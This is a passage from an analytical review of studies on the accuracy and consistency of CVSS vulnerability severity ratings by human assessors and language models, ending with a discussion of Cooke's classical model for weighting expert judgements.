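Self-rated expertise added little information beyond the test. People who called themselves advanced or expert were no more accurate than those who chose "intermediate". Both groups may have been somewhat more accurate than the 39 people who reported little or no expertise, though neither difference was significant. Low self-ratings might therefore be more credible than high ones. Participants' confidence in individual scores was no better a guide to how hard a flaw was to score. For the banking app, 58 of 99 participants agreed that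 they were fully confident in their score, and 58 of 99 put the flaw in a different severity band from the national database. For Acrobat, 54 were confident and only 34 chose a different band from the official example.

The course result provides almost no evidence about the effect of training, because only about a dozen people had taken either version of the course. The interval includes both moderate harm and a benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for using the documents.

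The whole model explained 11.8 per cent of the variance in accuracy. In a sample of this size, eleven predictors with no real effect would explain 5.6 per cent on average by fitting noise. The adjusted figure, which allows for this, is 6.5 per cent. With the other predictors held constant, the correlation between test score and accuracy is about 0.22. This is only slightly stronger than the link between reputation and accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops (0.19 with the sign reversed), but the sample here is much larger, so the correlation is easier to distinguish from chance.

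The test result is also the more robust of the two significant findings on knowledge. Its p-value, about 0.003, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eleven predictors, while the p-value for using the documents, about 0.02, would not. Both p-values are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers chose predictors partly by checking beforehand which ones were related to accuracy. Participants' opinion on whether to adapt the base score to local conditions was also a significant predictor, but the article's text and table give opposite directions for the effect.

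### Insight into severity or knowledge of the rules

The test questions and the reference answers come from the same documents. Someone who has learned the official conventions will therefore do well on the test and give ratings close to the reference answers, even with no special insight into how much harm a flaw can do.

On the availability question, a participant who thinks that losing access to data counts as a loss of availability has the CVSS definition wrong, but may still understand what the loss would mean for a hospital. On the impact question, 62 per cent of participants said that they imagine a realistic scenario. This was scored as wrong because CVSS calls for a reasonable worst case. If accuracy were measured by the damage attacks later cause, the realistic scenario might well give better ratings.

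The overlap is greatest for the use of documents. Wunder and colleagues took the Acrobat and Chrome flaws directly from FIRST's worked examples. A participant in the second group who had that document open could have copied four of the five marked answers. The survey question was about usual habits, so we don't know how many did this. Copying could produce the observed advantage without any improvement in judgement.

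The test result is harder to dismiss this way. Only two of the seven questions, on deceiving people and on damage that spreads, concern metrics that counted towards accuracy. The others are about impact, privileges and the conditions for an attack. People who knew those rules also did better on attack vector, user interaction and scope, so the test must have measured something broader than the marked answers. It could be general familiarity with CVSS, or a habit of reading carefully, which would presumably also help with other rating tasks.

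Even so, the marked answers are little guide to how well assessors judge harm, because the researchers left out the three impact metrics. They did so because a short description often doesn't reveal what data or services are at stake. Knowing the rules helps an assessor reproduce the maintainers' opinion, which Mell and colleagues found the formula represents well. This survey can't show whether knowing them also helps an assessor foresee real damage.

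Knowing the documents doesn't always give a scorer one clear answer, either, because they can conflict. The official example for Acrobat gives "local", but the same document recommends "network" if the victim could load the file either over a network or from the computer itself. A passage in the user guide also supports "local". A participant who had read only one of these passages could defend either answer, depending on which passage it was.

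### The same assessor nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 participants scored two of their four items again, mixed with two new ones. Sixty-eight per cent of them changed at least one severity rating.

| Item scored again | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script stored on a website (32 people) | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its version (32) | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat (27) | 15 | 6 | 6 |
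| Missing protection for a browser cookie (27) | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) moved to another band. They moved up about as often as down, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

The changes also seem to have been spread across participants rather than concentrated in a careless minority. If every participant had been equally likely to change a rating, we would expect 67 or 68 per cent to change at least one, which matches the observed 68 per cent. If a few people had changed both ratings and the rest neither, the share would have been well below that. This is a rough check, with only two ratings per person, but it gives no sign that some assessors are stable and others aren't.

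Memory probably did little to make the ratings look more stable than they were. *CVSS – Follow-up Survey – Questionnaire* records that only seven of the 31 people asked about a particular repeated item were sure they had seen it before.

However, the choice of items may exaggerate the instability. The researchers picked the stored script and the Acrobat flaw because participants had disagreed about them in the first survey. The other two items were security deficiencies, which arguably should not have a CVSS score. A small change in the score can also move a rating into a different band.

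This instability limits how well any trait can predict accuracy. The assessors gained little experience over the nine months, and their knowledge of security probably didn't change much. A trait that stays the same cannot explain a change in ratings. In the lens model, these assessors had low consistency (Rs), which reduces accuracy however good their knowledge is.

As in Burgman and colleagues' short tests, the size of the limit depends on how much of the variance in people's scores comes from stable differences between them. This share is called reliability:

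Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A standard estimate of reliability for a test with k questions marked right or wrong is:

Reliability = k / (k − 1) × [1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the scores]

Here p is the share of people who get a question right. The sum is the variance expected if everyone were equally skilled and answered each question independently. For the first group, the sum is 1.13 and the actual variance is about 1.69, which gives a reliability of 0.41. For the second group, the figures are 1.14 and 1.21, which give a reliability of 0.07. Both estimates are rough because the published standard deviations have one decimal place. The first may also be too high, because that group answered two nearly identical scope questions, which a person would tend to answer the same way.

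With an average reliability of about 0.24, even a perfect measure of skill would explain only about a quarter of the variance in accuracy, so the regression's 6.5 per cent is less weak than it looks. Wunder and colleagues conclude that inconsistency has more to do with CVSS itself than with the people who use it. The scope answers support this conclusion, but five marked answers per person were too few to learn much about the people. Four times as many answers of the same quality would raise the reliability to about 0.56.

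The median participant said that three people usually take part in a CVSS assessment at work, and 55 per cent said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Some organisations also seem to score consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the scores that organisations gave to flaws with identical descriptions and found little disagreement among Oracle's scores. Consistent scores can still be wrong if a company repeatedly applies a mistaken convention.

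### The 2015 survey and the national database

Holm and Afridi (2015), in *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, had 384 respondents score ten flaws each under an earlier version of the standard, version 2. Three flaws were the same for everyone, and seven were randomly selected from the US national database. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38 per cent of the evaluations differed in severity from the database.

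In the later survey, 46 per cent of ratings for the six ordinary flaws fell outside the band of the published score, which came from the national database for four flaws and from FIRST's examples for two. The gap between 38 and 46 per cent doesn't mean that assessors became worse, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that cause disagreement, while most of Holm and Afridi's were chosen at random. The database also sorted version 2 scores into three bands, compared with four under version 3 (not counting a score of zero), so version 2 left less room for a mismatch.

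For the stored script and Acrobat flaws, assessors disagreed with their own earlier ratings almost as often as with the published ones. In the main survey, 44 per cent of ratings differed in severity from the published one. When the same people rated these flaws again, 42 per cent differed from their own first answer.

Some of the 38 per cent may be cases in which the respondent was right and the national database was wrong. In a separate study of the database's users, Wunder (2024) found that most considered it clear and helpful, but some had come across incorrect entries and CVSS ratings they could not understand. Two senior members of the database's staff helped trace the problems, many of which came from limited resources or from the list of vulnerabilities that the database builds on.

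### Why the studies differ on years

Allodi and colleagues found that more years of experience were associated with fewer errors on two metrics, user interaction and privileges required. Wunder and colleagues found no effect of experience and treated the two results as conflicting, but the studies measured different things.

The later survey did not count the "privileges required" metric towards accuracy. It counted user interaction only for the first group, where user interaction made up two of the five answers and scope made up the other three. Experience does not seem to have helped anyone with scope, so any benefit it had on user interaction would be much weaker in the total.

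Among Allodi and colleagues' professionals, each year multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86 on user interaction and by 0.96 on attack vector. If the same held in the later survey, and years had no effect on scope, the diluted effect would be a coefficient of roughly 0.04 standard deviations per year. The actual estimate was 0.013, with an interval up to 0.05. This is lower than the earlier result would predict, but does not contradict it.

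The two studies also measured different kinds of experience. Allodi and colleagues counted years in security among people who had never scored with CVSS version 3, so experience could help them with an unfamiliar task. Wunder and colleagues counted years with CVSS among people who already used it. If most of the learning happens early, as the research on clinicians suggests, Wunder's participants may have been past the point where another year matters. In *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), 389 people recruited through two crowdsourcing sites scored flaws significantly better on later tasks than on earlier ones, which offers some support for early learning.

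The regression may also understate the benefit of experience because it holds test scores constant. If people learn the official rules over years of scoring and become more accurate as a result, that gain appears in the estimated effect of test scores, not of years. Estimating the total effect of experience would require leaving test scores out of the regression.

The earlier result came from only 13 people and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, so it could be a false positive. The simplest reading of both studies is that years of experience improve accuracy slightly at most, and that an employer learns more by testing people's knowledge of the rules than by asking how long they have followed them.

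### Version 4

FIRST released version 4 of CVSS in 2023, partly to make scoring more consistent, as Goloshubina notes in a research poster. Version 4 removed scope as a separate metric, and scorers now rate damage to other systems directly. It also split required user interaction into passive, such as visiting a web page, and active, such as dismissing a security warning. These changes address two of the three disagreements in the 2020 to 2021 survey.

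Wunder's research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) has set out to check whether the new metrics in CVSS version 4 make scoring more consistent. FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024) invited current CVSS users to take part until early June 2024. The group's project page, *Consistency of CVSS*, gives results only for version 3.1. If the new metrics do make scoring more consistent, accuracy scores should become more reliable, and a trait that affects accuracy should be easier to detect than it was among these 196 people.

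## How the information given to assessors changes their ratings

The studies so far mostly compared different people who had the same information. If a description leaves out a fact that decides the rating, even an excellent assessor has to guess. Re represents this limit in the lens model. Researchers can measure how much missing information matters by varying what they give the same assessors to read.

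### Sixteen flaws with added facts

In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), Allodi, Banescu and colleagues asked 67 students on a software security course to score 16 flaws with version 3 of CVSS. The students first attended a lecture on the standard that included a demonstration with five other flaws. They then had 90 minutes to score the 16. As in the experiment with professionals, the researchers marked the answers against those of the CVSS Special Interest Group and left out the scope metric.

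All the students read the public description of each flaw. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that received different additional text, taken from notes by the Special Interest Group. They then counted the information cues in each text by searching for keywords in four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples of keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The system or component that has the flaw | Server, operating system |
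| Attack | Who the attacker is and what they do | Man in the middle, remote authenticated user |
| Flaw type | The technical fault | Buffer overflow, cross-site scripting |
| Known threat | Whether attack code or incidents exist | Proof-of-concept, incident |

A mixed-effects regression for each metric related the number of cues to the odds of an error.

| Metric | Asset | Attack | Flaw type | Known threat |
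|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Attack complexity | 1.18 | 0.76* | 0.94 | 1.70* |
| User interaction | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.57* | 1.64* |
| Privileges required | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Confidentiality | 1.13 | 0.73* | 0.99 | 1.38* |
| Integrity | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Availability | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.32* |

*Odds ratios for an error for each additional standard deviation of cues in the added text, calculated from the published coefficients. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.*

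Students made fewer errors on attack complexity and confidentiality when they were given details of the attack, and fewer on user interaction when they were told the type of flaw. They made more errors on four of the seven metrics when they were given news of known threats. The largest increase was on attack complexity, where the news multiplied the odds of an error by 1.70 (a coefficient of 0.53). For a typical student and flaw, that corresponds to a rise in the error rate from 34 to 47 per cent.

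Added facts about the asset made no significant difference. Students made fewer errors on availability when the original description contained cues about the asset, but possibly more errors on attack vector. For example, one description of a flaw in virtualisation software mentions a process running on the machine, and 89 per cent of the students rated the attack vector as "local", although an attacker can reach that process with remote commands. The results for the original descriptions are weaker evidence than those for the added text, because every student read the same 16 descriptions, and those with many cues may describe flaws that are easier to rate.

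Of the 49 coefficients for cues in the seven regressions, eleven were significant, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The effect of threat news on attack complexity (p ≈ 0.0001) easily passes a Bonferroni correction, and the effect of flaw type on user interaction is right at the threshold. The other nine would not pass.

Counting keywords is also a crude way to measure information. One of the threat keywords was "exploit", which also appears in ordinary explanations of how an attack works, so some of the "threat" cues may not have been news of threats. The added text also came from the committee that set the reference answers, so it may have revealed the committee's reasoning. That could explain some of the benefit of the attack details, but it makes the harm from threat news more surprising.

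Neither the length of the original description nor the length of the addition had a significant effect on errors.

### Information compared with expertise

The researchers also considered the students' work experience, software engineering expertise, years of study and courses completed, but security expertise was the only trait they kept in the final regressions. Students with one standard deviation more security expertise had 0.79 times the odds of an error on user interaction and 0.78 times the odds on integrity. Their estimated odds of an error were also lower on the other metrics.

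In the questionnaire, students rated their own expertise and answered technical questions, getting 57 per cent of the security questions right on average. The article does not specify whether this expertise variable comes from the self-ratings, the technical questions or both, so the result is not evidence for testing assessors rather than asking them how much they know.

On the user interaction metric, a one-standard-deviation increase in cues about the flaw type reduced the odds of an error by 43 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the same increase in expertise. This ratio may not hold in general, because all the participants were students, and the gap in expertise between a student and an experienced professional is probably much wider than between two students on the same course. On all seven metrics, the flaws differed more in difficulty than the students differed in accuracy, even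 after the regression accounted for cues and expertise.

### One addition that helped and one that misled

CVE-2014-3566, known as POODLE, is a weakness in SSL 3.0, an old method of encrypting web traffic. The public description mentions "man in the middle attackers", who secretly place themselves between a victim and a website. The added text explained that the attacker must be able to alter the traffic between the two, that both sides must allow SSL 3.0, and that the victim has already visited the site. Students who read this text made fewer errors in rating user interaction, which the attack requires, and probably also in rating attack complexity, which is high.

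The answers on complexity and user interaction have a large effect on the score. Suppose an assessor judges that a flaw can be exploited over a network without privileges, and that its only impact is a low loss of confidentiality. The flaw scores 3.1 (low) if the assessor also chooses high complexity and required user interaction. With low complexity and no user interaction, it scores 5.3 (medium), which is above the payment-card limit of 4.

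The second flaw, CVE-2012-0384, lets a logged-in user of a Cisco network device run commands they shouldn't be allowed to run. The correct answer for privileges required is "low", since an ordinary account is enough. The added text described the flaw as "post authentication on the administrative interface". Students who read this made significantly more errors on privileges, probably because they thought the attacker had to be logged in as an administrator, when the attacker only needs to be able to reach the interface from inside the network.

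Changing the required privileges from "low" to "high" lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.2 if the attack is easy, remote and does serious damage of all three kinds. All of the added text was relevant, but a newcomer could easily misread it. Allodi, Banescu and colleagues chose both flaws because the added text had changed the error rate, so the two examples show how information can help or mislead, but not how often it does either.

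### Why news of attacks misleads

The base metrics describe what FIRST calls the intrinsic qualities of a flaw, which stay constant over time and across users' environments. News of an attack doesn't change the flaw or the damage it allows. An attack that works only under conditions the attacker can't control still has high complexity after people publish code for it, but a student who reads that such code exists may conclude that the attack is easy.

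News that somebody has published working attack code helps in judging risk because it makes an attack more likely. Suppose an attack would cost a company $100,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of happening this year. The expected loss is $5,000. If the news raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss becomes $20,000. An assessor who also raises the estimated damage to $150,000 because of the news counts it twice and gets an expected loss of $30,000.

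CVSS therefore handles this information separately. In version 4, the threat metrics adjust the score for published attack code and active exploitation, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Security experts in earlier research considered threat information among the most important for assessing a vulnerability, which is compatible with the students' results if the experts had overall risk in mind. A company could give its severity assessors descriptions without threat news and pass that news to whoever estimates likelihood.

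The experiment doesn't show that threat news inflates severity ratings, because the researchers recorded whether each answer was wrong but not whether it was too high or too low. They had expected the news to make attacks look easier, but had not predicted any effect on user interaction.

### Highlighting what is already there

A tool that points out useful cues should help assessors who overlook them. Zhang and colleagues tested one in *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring*, the crowdsourced study of 389 people. While a person scores a flaw, the tool highlights keywords but adds no facts.

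The tool did not consistently improve accuracy at any level of expertise. It could help with some types of flaw, such as those in which a program writes outside its allotted memory. It could also help with attack complexity, privileges required and scope, metrics on which professionals and students also made many mistakes in the earlier studies. The tool could also make people more confident, which is a drawback when it doesn't make them more accurate.

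In lens model terms, highlighting might improve an assessor's knowledge (G) or consistency (Rs), but it can't raise Re. We would expect these patchy results if people often notice the relevant words but don't know what to conclude from them, or if the relevant words aren't there. Because participants improved over successive tasks, the researchers suggest using the tool for training, though practice alone might produce a similar improvement.

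### Adding the company's network

Severity can also depend on where the affected system is. A flaw that exposes data matters more on a payment server than on a lobby screen. CVSS has environmental metrics that let a company adjust the base score to its own circumstances.

Allodi, Biagioni and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, tested how well 29 master's students could use these metrics. The students rated how much confidentiality, integrity and availability mattered for each affected system at two companies, before and after each company reorganised its network to meet payment-card rules. One company had four flaws in a flat network, which has no internal barriers, and the other had eight in a segmented network, which is divided into separate zones. A student was counted as correct if their score moved in the same direction as an expert's.

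The students were right 83 per cent of the time for the flat network and 59 per cent for the segmented one. Their security knowledge and work experience were not significantly related to their accuracy. In the segmented network, they did better on flaws in applications, such as a web browser, than on flaws in underlying systems, whose importance depends more on what those systems connect to.

Much of the gap may come from two of the eight flaws, so the evidence that a more complicated context makes accurate rating harder is weaker than it looks. The vast majority of students got these two wrong. If none had got either right, their accuracy on the other six would have been 79 per cent, close to the result for the flat network. All the students also rated the flat network first, so some may have been tired by the time they reached the second. A single expert supplied the reference answers,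 and nobody checked that expert's reading of the two difficult flaws.

### Six language models and 31,000 descriptions

Researchers can also separate the effect of information from that of the assessor by giving several language models the same text. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models only the public descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and compared the models' answers with the published ones. Half of the descriptions were no longer than 271 characters.

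| Metric | Always giving the most common answer | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 73% | 89% | 79% |
| Attack complexity | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| User interaction | 63% | 89% | 75% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 72% | 58% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% | 56% |
| Integrity | 37% | 78% | 56% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% | 51% |

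*Share of answers that matched the published rating.*

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on every metric except attack vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. Even GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate on attack complexity than a rule of always answering "low", and it got almost a third of the availability answers wrong.

The models made many of the same mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six were wrong about availability on 28.7 per cent of flaws and about attack complexity on 17.9 per cent. The second figure can't be a share of all flaws, because GPT-5 got attack complexity wrong on only 15.3 per cent of them. If the percentages are shares of the flaws that at least one model got wrong, all six models would still have been wrong about availability on at least 14 per cent of all flaws. If their errors were independent, that figure would be only about 0.4 per cent.

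Combining the models helped little for the same reason. A program that learned to weigh their six answers was right 79.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78.6 per cent for GPT-5 alone on the same flaws. Only scope improved by more than about one percentage point.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that many of the descriptions leave out facts the models need, such as which privileges an attacker must have. When the researchers asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified some of the flaws, missing information was one of the main reasons it gave, though a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence of what caused them.

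The models learned from much of the same public text, which may also have led them to make the same errors, such as treating most attacks as simple. That text almost certainly included some of the published ratings. When the researchers included each flaw's official identification number, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published rating. The researchers removed the numbers for the main test, but a model might still recall a rating from a distinctive description.

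A third possibility is that the published ratings, which the researchers treated as correct, contain errors. If a published rating was wrong, six models that read the description correctly would all appear to be wrong.

Human readers did not learn from the same collection of text as the models, so comparing the two helps check the role of training data. Airey (2026), in *High Accuracy, Low Understanding*, examined which words smaller language models relied on and found that correct answers often depended on indirect cues. People in an accompanying user study were uncertain in similar ways, and Airey attributes much of the disagreement to descriptions that leave too much out. This makes missing information a more likely explanation for many of the shared errors, though it doesn't rule out the others.

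Longer descriptions did not help the models or the 67 students. In a test with 1,000 flaws, adding the flaw's category and the affected product's name made no difference for the models either. Cues about the type of flaw did help students rate user interaction. The models may not have needed the category because they could already infer the type from the description.

### Where skill still matters

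Missing information can't explain why some models did much better than others with the same descriptions. Across all eight metrics, GPT-5 was right 79 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 was right 66 per cent. The gap on integrity was 22 percentage points. Jafarikhah and colleagues' results contradict their suggestion that the choice of model makes no inherent difference.

The effect of training is clearest in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a small language model that had learned to score flaws from the polished descriptions in the US national database. The model's average error on such descriptions was 0.89 points on the ten-point scale. The error rose 47 per cent, to 1.31 points, when the model scored early reports from bug trackers, mailing lists and similar sources, written on average 38 days before the official score appeared.

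Missing information does not explain the whole increase, even though the assessor had stayed the same. When the researchers trained a model of the same design on early reports, its average error on them was only 0.88 points. Most of the facts must have been in those reports, scattered among error logs and speculation, and the original model had not learned to find them. The researchers' full system, which removes irrelevant sentences and then uses different models for different metrics, reduced the average error on early reports to 0.72 points.

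The general-purpose models in the same study did not all struggle with the same metrics. Llama 4 Scout was right about confidentiality 85 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini. On attack complexity, GPT-4o mini was right 87 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 52 per cent. Since both models rated the same reports, the reports can't account for all of the errors.

Training a model on past ratings may improve its agreement with a database without improving its ability to judge harm, as with the scorers who knew the CVSS rules. The model can learn how analysts usually fill in a missing fact. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose language models usefully complemented specially trained ones when few past ratings were available. When there are no past ratings, as after a change to a new version of CVSS, general-purpose models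 are the only option.

### Fuller context

Some facts that assessors need are missing from any description of the flaw itself. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2020-21050, a flaw in a program that displays images in a text terminal. The faulty function reads an image from the computer's memory. Neither the function nor the repair shows whether the image came from the user's disk or from the internet, so an analyst who saw only these might answer "local" for the attack vector. But another function in the program has an option to skip security checks on web connections, which suggests that the program can fetch images from the internet itself. This supports the national database's answer, "network".

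The researchers built a system that searches a program's code for evidence of this kind and summarises what it finds for each metric. It discards most of the surrounding code, because irrelevant material could overwhelm the model that makes the final prediction. The system was 14.4 per cent more accurate than the best existing method they tested. The two also differed in ways other than the information they used, so the extra context may not account for all of the gain.

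A longer account by the person who found the flaw is a riskier source. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models the full text of 240 reports submitted to a bug bounty platform, which rewards people for finding flaws. Each report explains how to reproduce a flaw and what harm it could do, and the writer usually earns more if the flaw is more severe. With the best instructions, a model put 49.6 per cent of the reports in the correct severity band, compared with 39.2 per cent for always answering "medium".

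The errors tended to be overestimates, and every combination of model and instructions rated at least 45 per cent of the reports too high. When the researchers supplied a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. The models treated possible harm as if the report had demonstrated it, confused the amount of damage with a change of scope, and assumed the worst where information was missing. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, and reports seldom include the evidence needed to rule out such routes and justify a low score.

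One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A more advanced model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report had not claimed, and scored the flaw at 6.1. When Feng and colleagues rewrote the report to separate its author's observations from the author's claims, the same model scored the flaw at 4.2, closer to the national database's score. They tried this on only four reports, and for three of them the two published ratings disagreed. The eight models in the main test date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

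Some of the models' mistakes were simple arithmetic errors. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 both calculated a score of 9.8 from a set of answers for which the formula gives 10.0. A calculator would prevent such errors without any change to the model or the report.

### Who fills the gap

When a report leaves something out, professional analysts sometimes come close to assuming the worst, which Feng and colleagues count as an error. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/27/2026* (2026) compares a software company's ratings with those of analysts at NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For CVE-2025-31957, the company rated attack complexity as high and the loss of confidentiality as low. The analysts rated complexity as low and the loss as high, and explained the second rating with "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed".

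The other six answers matched. If the flaw does not affect availability, the company's answers give a score of 2.6, below the payment-card limit, and the analysts' give 5.7, above it. The company may know of a limit on the damage that it hasn't published, or it may prefer a lower score for its own product. A more experienced analyst with the same description could not tell which, but one more sentence from the company about what an attacker can read might settle it.

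## Choosing assessors by test and combining different skills

Among the 196 vulnerability scorers, a seven-question test of the CVSS rules predicted accuracy better than years of experience did. An institution can ask every candidate questions with known answers, then choose or weight assessors by their scores. Analysts of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions have done this since the 1990s.

### How the classical model scores an expert

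Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced the classical model in 1988. It is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgements from experts. Each expert answers the study's questions and a set of test questions from the same field, typically about ten. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them when they respond.

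For each question, an expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5 per cent of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45 per cent in each of the middle bins and 5 per cent in the highest. The calibration score measures how well the observed shares match these. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

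T = 2N × sum over the bins of s × ln(s / p)

Calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds T

Here N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, and p is the expected share. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The score is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

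| | Lowest bin | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest bin | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

Expert B's 90 per cent ranges missed the true value six times in ten, when they should have missed it about one time in ten. The score does not measure how close the middle estimate was to the true value, which was all that counted in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

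An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and all the experts' quantiles, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. The score for that question is:

Information = sum over the bins of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the fraction of the interval that a bin covers. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. If expert A gives 20, 50 and 80, the bins cover 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 of the interval, and the information score is 0.23. If expert B gives 45, 50 and 55, the score is 1.76. The analyst averages these scores over the test questions.

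An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If both experts give similar ranges on every question, this product is 0.125 for expert A and 0.003 for expert B, so expert A gets about 98 per cent of the weight. Expert B is nearly eight times as informative, but expert A's calibration score is about 300 times as high. The analyst usually scores the weighted panel on the test questions as if it were another expert, and picks the cut-off that gives the panel the highest product. Any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.55 would exclude expert B.

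Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether this scoring encourages experts to answer each question honestly. With ten questions, it may not. Expert A could raise the calibration score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately giving a false range for one question, because 90 per cent ranges should miss about one answer in ten. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, defend the scoring by arguing that it rewards honesty in the long run, but few panels answer enough questions for that to be very reassuring.

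### Performance weights compared with equal weights

Most experts score badly. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies, and 75 per cent scored below 0.05. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports about the same share among 530 experts in 49 later studies.

Some of these low scores are undeserved. An unexpected worldwide rise in terrorism would make an expert wrong about several regions at once, and the formula would count each miss as separate evidence. For three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. But even if the questions in every study carried only as much information as half that many independent ones, just over half of the 453 experts would still score below 0.05.

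Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave the panel a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Clemen's other objection is that comparisons like this one test the weights on the same questions used to set them. In an earlier set of studies, Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used the reweighted panel to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.21).

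Removing single questions biases the test against performance weights, as Colson and Cooke show with a coin example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and another at 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the panel correctly puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second based on the remaining tosses. The panel then gives only a 32 per cent chance of tails for the removed toss, which came up tails. Removing any toss shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about it. The example uses simpler weights than the classical model does, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

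Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the test questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to set the experts' weights for predicting the other half. Colson and Cooke later used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, averaging the results over all possible splits. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended that analysis from 33 studies to 49.

| Analysis | Questions used to test the weights | Performance weights did better in |
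|---|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke | The same ones that set them | 32 of 33 studies |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | The other half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Colson and Cooke | The remaining 20 per cent | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | The remaining 20 per cent | 42 of 49 studies |

Cooke's article gives a probability of 0.0012 for winning 20 or more of 26 comparisons by chance, but that is the probability of winning 21 or more. The correct figure is 0.005. The results of the two larger analyses would also be very unlikely if the weights made no difference.

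Clemen was still right that the original comparisons overstated the method's advantage. In the 33 studies, performance weights multiplied the combined score by an average of 3.4 when the weights were set and tested on the same questions, but by only 1.4 on questions held back for testing. The advantage also came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. On held-back questions in the 49 studies, the calibration score averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

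*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises a further objection: the combined score also sets the weights, so using it to judge the result favours performance weighting. Holding back questions doesn't solve this problem. The distance between the panel's median and the truth is a more neutral measure. In an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of predictions on held-back questions.

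Cooke and colleagues measured how much different ways of combining experts' judgements reduced error, though without holding back any questions for testing. Compared with a simple average of the experts' medians, combining their full distributions reduced the error by 32 per cent with equal weights and 39 per cent with performance weights. (They report improvements of 46 and 65 per cent because they divide the larger error by the smaller one.) Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions, which does not require testing the experts.

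A short test often can't identify the best expert reliably. In an ice-sheet study, researchers asked 20 experts 16 test questions and calculated the experts' weights from each of the 560 possible subsets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight on at least one subset, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100 per cent depending on the subset. Calleo's simulations suggest dropping the optimised cut-off, which put almost all the weight on one or two experts and improved predictions little or not at all over equal weights. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 per cent.

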